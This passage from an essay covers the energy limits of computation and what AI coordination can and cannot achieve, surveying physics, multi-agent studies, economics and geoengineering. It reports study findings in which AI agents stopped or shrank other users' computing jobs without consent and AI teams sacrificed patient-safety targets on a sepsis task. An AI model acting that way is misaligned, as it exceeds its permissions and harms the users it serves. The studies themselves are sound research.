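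Their limit was also the one for 4.2 kelvin, about a seventieth of the room-temperature value, and keeping a circuit that cold takes energy. By Gurses's figures, a large helium plant uses about 230 joules to remove one joule of heat. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, estimates that a proposed gate based on electron spins could dissipate about 100 times the 4-kelvin limit if it performed as well as a device already demonstrated. Including refrigeration, that comes to about 300 times the room-temperature limit. This would still be much better than present gates, and Loss expects that better devices could get below the 4-kelvin limit.

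### Waiting for a colder universe

Refrigerating a computer does not get around the Landauer limit for erasure. If a cold computer pumps its heat into a warm room, erasing each bit takes at least as much energy, including the energy for refrigeration, as it would at the room's temperature. Reducing that minimum requires naturally cold surroundings. In space a computer can radiate heat into a sky at 2.7 kelvin, but cold objects radiate very slowly. Gurses calculates that to release its heat at 3 kelvin, a Type II civilisation would need a sphere with a radius of 2.3 × 10^15 metres, about 15,000 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

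The universe cools as it expands, so a civilisation could get more computation from each joule by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, or lying dormant as some animals do through a hot season. In about 1.4 trillion years the background temperature will reach its minimum of roughly 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. By the Landauer formula, a joule would then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does now, a gain equivalent to three full Kardashev types.

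Civilisations would still have a reason to wait if they used reversible computing. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even a perfectly reversible computer must erase bits when it corrects errors or prepares blank memory. Errors are certain over long enough periods, so every civilisation will eventually run out of energy.

Bennett, whose work made reversible computing possible, was among the critics of this idea, with Hanson and Riedel, in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that the scarce resource is order, meaning matter's distance from thermal equilibrium, rather than energy. A civilisation with one hot body and one cold body can run a heat engine between them, use the work to erase bits and put the resulting disorder into the cold body. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium,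 not on the temperature of the sky.

Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. The reply is convincing, because the factor of 10^30 is calculated on the assumption that all disorder must go into the sky, but the present universe is full of matter that could absorb it.

The arguments on both sides of this debate favour growth over efficiency. Aestivating civilisations expand first, to secure the materials they will use later, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling sky is one more reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible. Aestivation also requires coordination from the start, so Sandberg and colleagues assume that these civilisations have already solved their coordination problems. Otherwise, some members would start using the resources early.

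### What an operation is worth

A scale of operations doesn't measure what the operations achieve. Gurses acknowledges that a random pattern and a working machine count equally if they contain the same number of chosen bits. The scale also leaves out heating, moving and most transformations of matter. If a country doubled its steel production without using more energy, its Ξ would stay the same. And Ω is calculated as if a civilisation used all its power for operations, but data centres use less than 1% of humanity's power.

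Sharma deals with the last problem by including the fraction of power, f, that a civilisation devotes to computing:

C = f P η,

where η is the number of operations per joule. Sharma then divides C by 10^16 operations per second, a rough estimate for a human brain that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. With all its present power humanity could run about 2 billion brain-equivalents. Its AI hardware in 2024 amounted to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.1 million on the same estimate. Sharma concludes that allocation is the constraint, and that the energy supply is not.

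That supports the view that humanity could have far more machine intelligence without climbing the Kardashev scale, but the headline comparison overstates how much more. People can't give up food, heating and transport to run computers, and the calculation applies an efficiency per joule of electricity to primary energy, which inflates the total by a factor of about 2.3. If AI used 1% of primary energy, today's hardware would provide 8 to 50 times the computation of 2024. That would also require building the chips and power stations. Sharma adds that the scale doesn't measure who would have access to the result.

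Gurovich proposes dividing the world's energy production by the number of hashes that Bitcoin miners compute each second. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from other data, and miners compete by calculating hashes until one meets a set condition. The measure is appealing because anyone can check the hash total. It fell by 14 orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024, which Gurovich interprets as computation becoming more efficient.

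However, this measure is a poor guide to efficiency. Its numerator is all the energy the world produces, not just the energy miners use, so it would halve if miners bought twice as many machines of the same design. World energy production changed by only about 30% over the period, so nearly all of the trend comes from the growth of mining. More hashing doesn't mean more useful work either, because Bitcoin makes its puzzle harder as miners join. Gurovich accepts that other measures of computation would give different results, and that this one would no longer be justified if mining stalled permanently.

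Sagan suggested a separate scale, with lettered levels, for how much information a civilisation holds. *From Earthbound to Stars* combines information with energy, population and the mass of what a civilisation has built into one index. Such an index is broader, but much of it still measures size. Better coordination might let people live well with fewer buildings, which would lower their civilisation's score.

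None of these measures tracks coordination, which does not increase in proportion to computation. A planner who checks every combination of n yes-or-no decisions must check 2^n of them, so 500,000 times as much computation would allow only about 19 more decisions. Better algorithms can avoid most of this checking, and AI may find many of them, but that improvement would come from the algorithms, not from more computation per joule.

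Based on the doubling times in Electronic Design, computers now do more than 100,000 times as much computation per joule as they did in 1987, when governments reached the ozone agreement. That gain is almost as large as the one that remains before the Landauer limit, yet climate agreements have not become proportionally easier to reach. The next gain may help more, because AI can now do things that no computer could do in 1987, including drafting and negotiating. If it does, the improvement will come from how AI uses the computation, since having much more of it was not enough before.

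## What coordination costs in energy, equipment and delay

Coordination uses energy, equipment and time, which reduces what it saves. AI systems need electricity, chips and grid connections, participants spend time on each other's messages, and signals take time to arrive. Some of these requirements grow faster than the number of participants.

### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, or 55 gigawatts on average. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives world electricity use as 28,200 terawatt-hours, so data centres used 1.7% of it. That matches Gurses's figure of 0.7% of primary energy, because about two-fifths of primary energy goes to generating electricity. In its 2026 update, the IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and its *World Energy Outlook* of November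 2026 gives about 1,000. That would be 1.4% of today's primary energy supply.

AI accounts for only part of this. Enlit, a trade publication, reports that AI-focused data centres will triple their use to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.2% of primary energy. Nobody measures how much of this computing is used for coordination. AI data centres also generate videos, write essays and train new models, while conventional ones have long handled forms of coordination such as airline bookings, payments and email. Data centres therefore use less than 0.7% of the world's energy for coordination, and probably much less.

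Suppose that coordination takes a share c of a civilisation's energy and multiplies the services it gets from the rest by f. The net factor is then

f (1 − c),

so coordination saves energy overall as long as c is below 1 − 1/f. For the generous estimate of what coordination could do without new devices, a factor of 2.7, the limit is 63% of all energy. For the uses of AI that companies have already tried, with a factor of about 1.03, it is only 3%. By 2030 all data centres together could take almost half of that, although most of their work will have other purposes.

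AI hardware is becoming more efficient, but AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, use a lot of computation. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that agents, video generation and advanced reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per query as a simple chatbot. Coordination would rely heavily on agents, so today's chatbots are a poor guide to its energy use.

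### Chips, transformers and grid connections

Equipment will probably limit AI-enabled coordination before energy does. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) names six bottlenecks for new data centres: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. Because of these bottlenecks, the IEA has kept its 2030 projection close to the one it made in 2025, even though people are using AI much more.

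The number of proposed projects is also straining planning and regulatory systems, delaying grid connections and other approvals, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Eco-Business reports that by 2027 a single rack of servers in an advanced data centre could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, so a local grid may need rebuilding before it can supply a new site.

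Four of the six bottlenecks involve equipment that a country also needs to expand its energy supply. For example, a transformer used to connect a data centre is unavailable for a solar farm. For the next few years, AI-enabled coordination and energy growth will therefore compete for some of the same factories, engineers and permits.

Coordination also needs equipment outside data centres. An AI system can match electricity demand to wind power only if it has meters for both, a network to carry the readings, and batteries or machines that can respond. Fitting all this to millions of buildings and machines is slow, much like fitting insulation.

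### The number of links

Even with enough equipment, a large group cannot coordinate by having everybody consult everybody else. If each of n participants has a link to every other, the number of links is

n (n − 1) / 2.

Connecting every pair of participants directly takes 45 links for ten participants and 499,500 for 1,000. If eight billion people each spent one second a year talking to every other person, each would need about 250 years of conversation per year.

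A hierarchy needs far fewer links. Suppose 1,000 workers report to 100 supervisors, who report to ten managers, who report to one director. This takes 1,110 links, and a message between any two workers passes through at most six. But the hierarchy loses detail. If each supervisor and manager condenses ten reports into one of the same length, the director reads ten reports, a hundredth of what the workers wrote. The director is also a bottleneck, and a mistake at the top affects everybody.

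A market can work with even less communication. A baker deciding how much flour to buy needs to know the price but not the reasons for it, such as a drought or a rail strike. Friedrich Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), and it remains the standard case for markets over central planning. But prices can leave things out, such as the delay that drivers in Pigou's example cause one another. Prices are also a poor way to coordinate investments that are useful only together, such as a mine and the railway that serves it.

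Using a market also has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing agreements. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because giving an instruction is sometimes cheaper than negotiating a contract. A company stops growing when arranging one more task internally would cost as much as buying it. AI could reduce the costs of both internal management and market transactions, so it might lead to larger or smaller companies.

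### What AI agents spend on teamwork

AI agents read and write much faster than people, but they still have to exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) measured the overhead of these exchanges in the largest controlled comparison so far. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning. The study used nine models from three companies, which gave 260 combinations, and kept the tools, instructions and reasoning budget the same. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response, and tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.

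| Arrangement | Turns per task | Tasks solved | Successes per token, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1 |
| Separate agents whose answers are combined | 11.4 | 37.0% | 0.63 |
| Agents that all talk to one another | 26.1 | 47.7% | 0.35 |
| A coordinator and its helpers | 27.7 | 46.3% | 0.32 |
| A coordinator, with helpers who also talk | 44.3 | 45.2% | 0.20 |

On average, then, teams that communicated solved about as many tasks as one agent but used three to five times as many tokens per success. Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator solved 63% of tasks against 35% for single agents, because different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making an object in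 that test takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams had one agent look up the recipe and another check the materials, although a single agent could do both almost immediately.

Adding agents seldom helped when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the study, Kim and colleagues call this threshold a practical rule rather than a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the cases they tested it on. As models improve, more of today's tasks will pass the threshold, and teams will be useful mainly for harder ones.

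Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns,

T = 2.72 (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times as many as for one. For 1,000 agents it would give about 400,000. But the curve rests on averages for small teams, and at three agents one arrangement already took more than twice as many turns as another. It describes those arrangements better than it describes team size in general.

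Some of the limit comes from the work itself. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use for groups of processors. If agents can do a fraction p of a job in parallel and the rest must happen in sequence, s agents can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This formula has the same form as the one for a civilisation's overall energy factor, with time in place of energy. If half of a job must be done in sequence, even a million agents can at most double its speed.

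Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents programming jobs with 20 parts. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents divided the work themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, started on parts before the earlier ones were ready, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Fixed assignments did make agents wait longer for the slowest one, and when a job was mostly sequential, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens for a speedup of only 1.13.

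Other recent experiments also found that the overhead of communication often outweighs its benefits. In *COOP²* (2026), doubling a team from three agents to six in a survival game nearly doubled the messages in most settings without reliably raising the score. With the strongest model, GPT-5.4, adding a coordinator to a team of three cut its score by two-thirds, because the agents' separate plans were already good. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents, using two much newer models at two levels of effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much and scored significantly higher in only one of the four settings.

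The best team size depends heavily on what researchers measure. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size. The total matters more for electricity use, and by that measure one agent was best. Wu and colleagues also designed a team in which specialists work mainly through a coordinator. It completed 84% of the required features, against 51% for an existing system of specialised agents, but used four times as many tokens despite making a third fewer calls to the model. Reducing the number of links between agents therefore does not necessarily reduce the energy used.

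Communication is most useful when one agent's discovery can save the others work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues let agents share their findings while they worked on unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many problems as four times that number of agents working separately. If every agent used the same amount of energy, that would be an energy-equivalent factor of 4. In another test, four agents that shared findings wrote a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits. The best program by a human was 2,461 bytes, and the best by four separate agents was 3,160 bytes. Separate agents could do better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure.

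The strongest evidence against a low limit on team size comes from Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens, directed by a researcher, took 11 days and used about 6 billion output tokens. The larger team used a third as many tokens and had one lead and 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, so each agent needed one connection to the database instead of 999 to the other agents.

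That comparison does not isolate the effect of team size, because the larger team had a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof. Mathematics suits large teams unusually well, since it divides into separate statements and a computer can check each one. Martin reports that when agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

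No program can check whether a plan for a global economy is right, and the economy's participants do not all take instructions from one leader. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, but struggle when they must deal with each other as peers with their own goals. So far, AI teams have done better on work that resembles a single large project than on work that resembles a society.

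### How much of an economy goes into coordination

In *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870–1970* (1986), the economic historians John Wallis and Douglass North estimated that coordination accounted for about a quarter of US output in 1870 and about half in 1970. They counted everything produced by industries that mainly arrange exchanges, such as banking, insurance, real estate, and wholesale and retail trade. In other industries, they counted the pay of managers, clerks, accountants and others whose job is to arrange work or sales. They also included government services that protect property and enforce contracts.

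If AI did all of that work without using any resources, and the people and equipment it freed were as productive elsewhere, the output of everything else could double. The energy-equivalent factor would be less than 2, because offices use little energy for the income they generate, and a factory that hired a former clerk would need more energy. Even if doubling output took no extra energy, multiplying 2 by the earlier estimate of 2.7 would give a factor of about 5, a hundredth of the factor needed to match Type I.

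The estimate of one half could be too high or too low. Shops store and move goods as well as selling them, and a foreman may spend the morning arranging work and the afternoon doing it, so part of what Wallis and North counted is ordinary production. But they left out the hours people spend queuing, comparing prices and filling in forms, as well as the deals nobody makes because they would be too much trouble to arrange. AI might make many of those deals possible, and the gain could exceed what it saved on existing deals.

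The trend suggests that AI may not shrink the sector. Between 1870 and 1970 the telephone, the typewriter and the first computers made it far cheaper to exchange and record information, yet the share of output spent on coordination doubled. Cheaper coordination let people specialise more, and a more specialised economy has more to coordinate. AI could have the same effect, so that the economy produces more but still spends at least as large a share of its resources on coordination.

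### Hearing and acting in time

More computers and better-organised teams cannot shorten the time a signal needs to cross a given distance. No signal travels faster than light, and a controller must hear about a disturbance, decide what to do and send a response before the disturbance becomes too large to handle. If the disturbance doubles every T_d and the whole process takes a time τ, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

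2^(τ/T_d).

The response usually has to be stronger by about the same factor. The table shows how this limits a controller at one end of a civilisation when it responds to a disturbance at the other. The last column assumes that the controller decides instantly and can still cope after the disturbance has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings.

| Distance | Signal time, one way | Round trip | Shortest doubling time it can handle |
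|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway round Earth, by optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Across Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 10 months |
| Across the Galaxy | about 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 20,000 years |

Central control weakens with size because signals take longer to travel greater distances, while fires, epidemics and market panics spread no more slowly in a larger system. If a disturbance grows exponentially, doubling the distance squares the factor by which it grows before a response arrives, so a tenfold increase becomes a hundredfold one. Moving the controller to the middle halves the longest delay, but this helps little across a galaxy.

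On Earth, the speed of light rarely limits coordination. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold if governments take a month to respond. If AI helped them respond within three days, they would face an outbreak about 500 times smaller. Faster coordination is probably most useful here, and the gain requires almost no energy. But the gain depends on how quickly clinics report cases and officials act, because fast analysis cannot make up for a report that arrives three weeks late.

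Faster thinking can also make distances matter more. To a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, a 0.2-second round trip to the other side of the planet would seem as long as three minutes does to us. The machine's surroundings could change a great deal before an answer arrived. A civilisation of such machines might find it as awkward to run Earth from one place as people would find it to run the Solar System.

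Engineers deal with delay by letting local equipment act first. On a power grid, protective switches cut off a damaged line in a fraction of a second without waiting for a signal from the control room, which sets their rules in advance and adjusts the system afterwards. Larger civilisations could do the same, with a distant centre handling slow or predictable changes and local controllers handling everything else. The centre must then foresee the situations its rules will have to cover, and the local controllers may work against one another in any it fails to foresee.

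Across a galaxy, even changing the rules would take 100,000 years. Only one kind of singleton Bostrom describes could plausibly work at that distance, the kind in which every settlement already holds the same values or follows the same moral code. It would need no orders from a centre, but if one settlement's values drifted, a response from the far side of the Galaxy would take 200,000 years to arrive.

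## Why better computation does not by itself produce agreement

On one planet, signals arrive almost instantly, and AI can compare more plans than any human staff could read. People may still fail to agree because they don't know what others know or want, because they can't trust one another's promises, or because they want different things. AI can help a good deal with missing information, somewhat with weak promises, and very little with conflicting aims.

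### The facts a planner needs

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not run an economy sensibly. Without markets for machines and materials it would have no prices, and so no way to compare their possible uses. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for every good, and the managers of state firms would produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up:

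new price = old price + k × (demand − supply),

where k sets the size of each step. In a later essay, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age, which computers could now outdo.

He was right about the arithmetic. Suppose an economy makes a billion kinds of product, each from 100 others. If d lists the goods that people are to receive and A records how much of each input goes into each product, then total output x must satisfy

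x = Ax + d.

A computer can start with d, add the inputs needed to make d, then the inputs for those inputs, and so on. If inputs account for half the value of output, each round halves the remaining error, and 40 rounds reduce it to a trillionth of its starting size. The 40 rounds take 4 trillion multiplications. El Capitan can do more than a billion billion operations a second, so it would finish in a few thousandths of a second even if moving the data slowed it a thousandfold.

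Hayek's objection was about where the numbers in A and d come from. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is about to fail or which customer would accept a substitute. People don't write most of it down, and they often discover what they want only when they have to choose.

AI weakens this objection without removing it. Sensors now record a great deal that only a foreman used to know, and language models can read maintenance notes and customer complaints that no earlier planning system could use. But people also have reasons to hide what they know. In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials under pressure to show that the Great Leap Forward was working reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those reports, and a faster computer using the same figures would have set the same quotas. By most estimates, the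 famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

Satellites and AI could have exposed the false harvest figures, because anyone can photograph a field. They help much less when only one person knows the missing fact, such as the lowest price a landowner would accept.

### What AI mediators have achieved

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in the journal *Science* in 2024, is the best-known attempt to find out what a group could jointly accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice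 election. The members vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the machine revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That lead is modest, but the machine took seconds while the humans took minutes. Tessler and colleagues add that the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers warranted.

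However, people in these groups only had to endorse a statement, not pay a tax or give up land. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators with real money at stake. Groups of three discussed how to divide a donation budget among charities, and their choices determined where $7,200 went. In two studies with 879 participants, the facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although people preferred having them. The discussions lasted only five minutes and the models were small, so better models and longer discussions might produce more agreement.

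AI may help more by preparing people to disagree well. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. All 1,173 participants then discussed a policy in groups of three. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The gains were largest where members disagreed. But groups scored well by giving good reasons, showing respect and trying to find common ground, which they could do without reaching agreement.

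Such tools also need people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would have to trust their representatives, and an agreement between AI representatives does not change the minds of the people they represent.

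### Bargains between AI agents

Some economists would rather have people trade than deliberate. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours would reach an efficient deal about smoke whether the law gave the factory a right to pollute or the neighbours a right to clean air. In practice, transaction costs rule out such a deal when there are thousands of neighbours, so governments impose a single rule.

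In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks diesel lorries to pay a fee for using their street. Each lorry's agent instantly works out whether to pay or go round, and a neighbour on the way to hospital pays nothing. Work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies in computing. Obadia (2026) makes a similar case in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency.

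Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect AI agents to search more widely and negotiate for longer than people can. Agents could also make better matching systems practical, including ones that need every participant to rank all the options. But when AI makes applying for a job almost effortless, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may also get better at hiding their real prices. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, but it largely failed to. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

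Even if bargaining took no time or money, it would miss some worthwhile deals. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a machine at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and each knows only their own value. The seller can gain by overstating their value, and the buyer by understating theirs. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile sale in such cases unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example completes the sale only if the buyer values the machine at least $25 more than the seller does. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but captures 84% of the total gain, because the deals it misses are the ones with the smallest gains.

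This limit comes from people's incentive to be dishonest, so a faster computer cannot remove it. The loss is also fairly small. Even if everything people got from energy came through bargains like this one, removing the loss would be worth only as much as having about 1.2 times the energy.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes six AI tools, including a neutral mediator that both sides can speak to in confidence. Forethought accepts that one side will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator and hopes to make this rare.

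Agreement is harder to reach in large groups. In another of Krier's examples, a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, and each has a reason to hold out for more money. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every member can refuse and no outside money comes in, the chance of agreement on a shared project can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the group as a whole would gain. Krier suggests charging homeowners a fee based on the price they demand, so that exaggeration becomes expensive. That could work, but only because homeowners could no longer refuse at no cost, and someone would have to impose the fee.

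### Promises nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fail to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys things they could have shared. His reasons included that governments bluff about their strength and can't commit themselves to keeping a deal.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 10, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Any division that gives both more than 40 is better than war. But A is growing stronger, and in a few years its chance of winning will be 80%. It could then expect 70 from fighting and would accept nothing less, which would leave B with 30 at most. B can get 40 by attacking now. Both would prefer a permanent 50–50 split, but A cannot bind itself to respect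 the split once it is stronger, so B attacks. (The example assumes that most of the territory's value lies in later years, so that A can't buy B off with a concession today.)

Neither country has made a mistake, and better advice would not help either. They lack a way to ensure that promises are kept. AI could help check whether they are. Forethought's tools include an AI auditor that would examine a party's secrets and report only whether it had kept its word, and an AI arbitrator that could settle disputes cheaply and release money held in escrow. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not available today.

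Software also allows a new kind of promise. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation becomes safe if each player acts through a program that reads the other's code and cooperates only if the two programs are identical. This fails if either player can swap programs after the inspection, so the players have to trust the hardware to run the code that was inspected.

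An audit reveals a broken promise but does not punish it. Krier relies on courts for that, and concedes that nobody can enforce a contract against the ruler who controls the courts. He hopes that public records would at least make cheating more embarrassing. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute, its publisher, objected that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and then bribe the enforcer. Governments have no court above them to enforce their agreements with one another.

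AI could also make commitment harder. In Fearon's example, the danger comes from the expected rise in A's strength. A government that expects AI to give a rival a rapid military advantage has the same reason to act early, and the faster AI improves, the less time there is to arrange safeguards.

### Conflicting aims

If A's strength stayed the same, a computer could work out that every division between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both countries than war. It could not determine which division they should choose, because any land one country gains, the other loses. Coase's smoke example also involves a conflict over who gets what. Bargaining may produce an efficient result whoever starts with the legal right, but that right determines who pays whom. Krier notes that a poor farmer might sell a right to clean air cheaply just because he needs cash, and thinks that democratic politics has to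 settle who starts with which rights.

AI agents that represent different people already run into such conflicts. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce. In some runs a single coordinator served all the users. In others each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5. For the computing budget and the release queue, the figures are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

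| What the users shared | One coordinator | One agent per user | One agent per user, after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| A queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

With the computing budget, the coordinator got about twice as much value as the teams from the same allowance. Nobody tested whether doubling the teams' allowance would have closed the gap, so this isn't quite an energy-equivalent factor of 2. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

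Some of these failures came from missing information and were easy to fix. The personal assistants often placed an order before reading a message about it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the check.

Elsewhere, the agents had the facts and still did badly. At the clinic, a patient's details sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 teams failed to place such a patient, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The remedy was a firm instruction to book urgent patients the same day, which meant moving someone else. In the software queue, the remedy was the release manager's order of priority. In both cases, a human had already decided whose needs came first, and the agents carried out that decision well.

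When agents built on OpenAI and Qwen models shared a computing budget, they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but users might well prefer a less efficient system that leaves their work alone.

### Teams that share a goal

Agents can fail as a group even when their aims match. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread themselves over shared capacity to complete eight jobs. The agents reasoned alike, so they tended to make the same choice. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed 6.0 jobs on average. That rose to 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. The agents needed a way to act differently from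 one another, which thinking harder about the same evidence does not provide.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. Each team had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

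Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did, and a more capable model did not guarantee a better team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the two least capable models, it was only 1 to 5 points lower. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

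Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility, in which each member assumes that a problem is somebody else's job. Agents finished their own parts but often never tested the whole system. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety goals. These results come only from Claude models, though the problem is familiar in large organisations.

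### Who would set the level of aerosol cooling

Cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols faces all these obstacles. The technology is within reach, and offsetting one watt per square metre of heating might cost $15 billion a year. More than a dozen countries each spend more than that on defence, but nobody has the authority to decide how much to cool the planet.

Because solar geoengineering is cheap and affects every country, the country that wants the most cooling can set the level for all. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman call this the "free driver" problem. Suppose five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If nobody stops the country that wants 1.5 degrees, all five get 1.5. A majority vote with one vote per country would settle on the middle value, 0.5. If each country's harm grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level,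 0.64 degrees does the least total harm, and 1.5 degrees does more harm than no cooling.

AI could calculate all of these instantly and improve the climate forecasts on which countries base their preferences, but it cannot determine whether Tuvalu and India should have equal votes.

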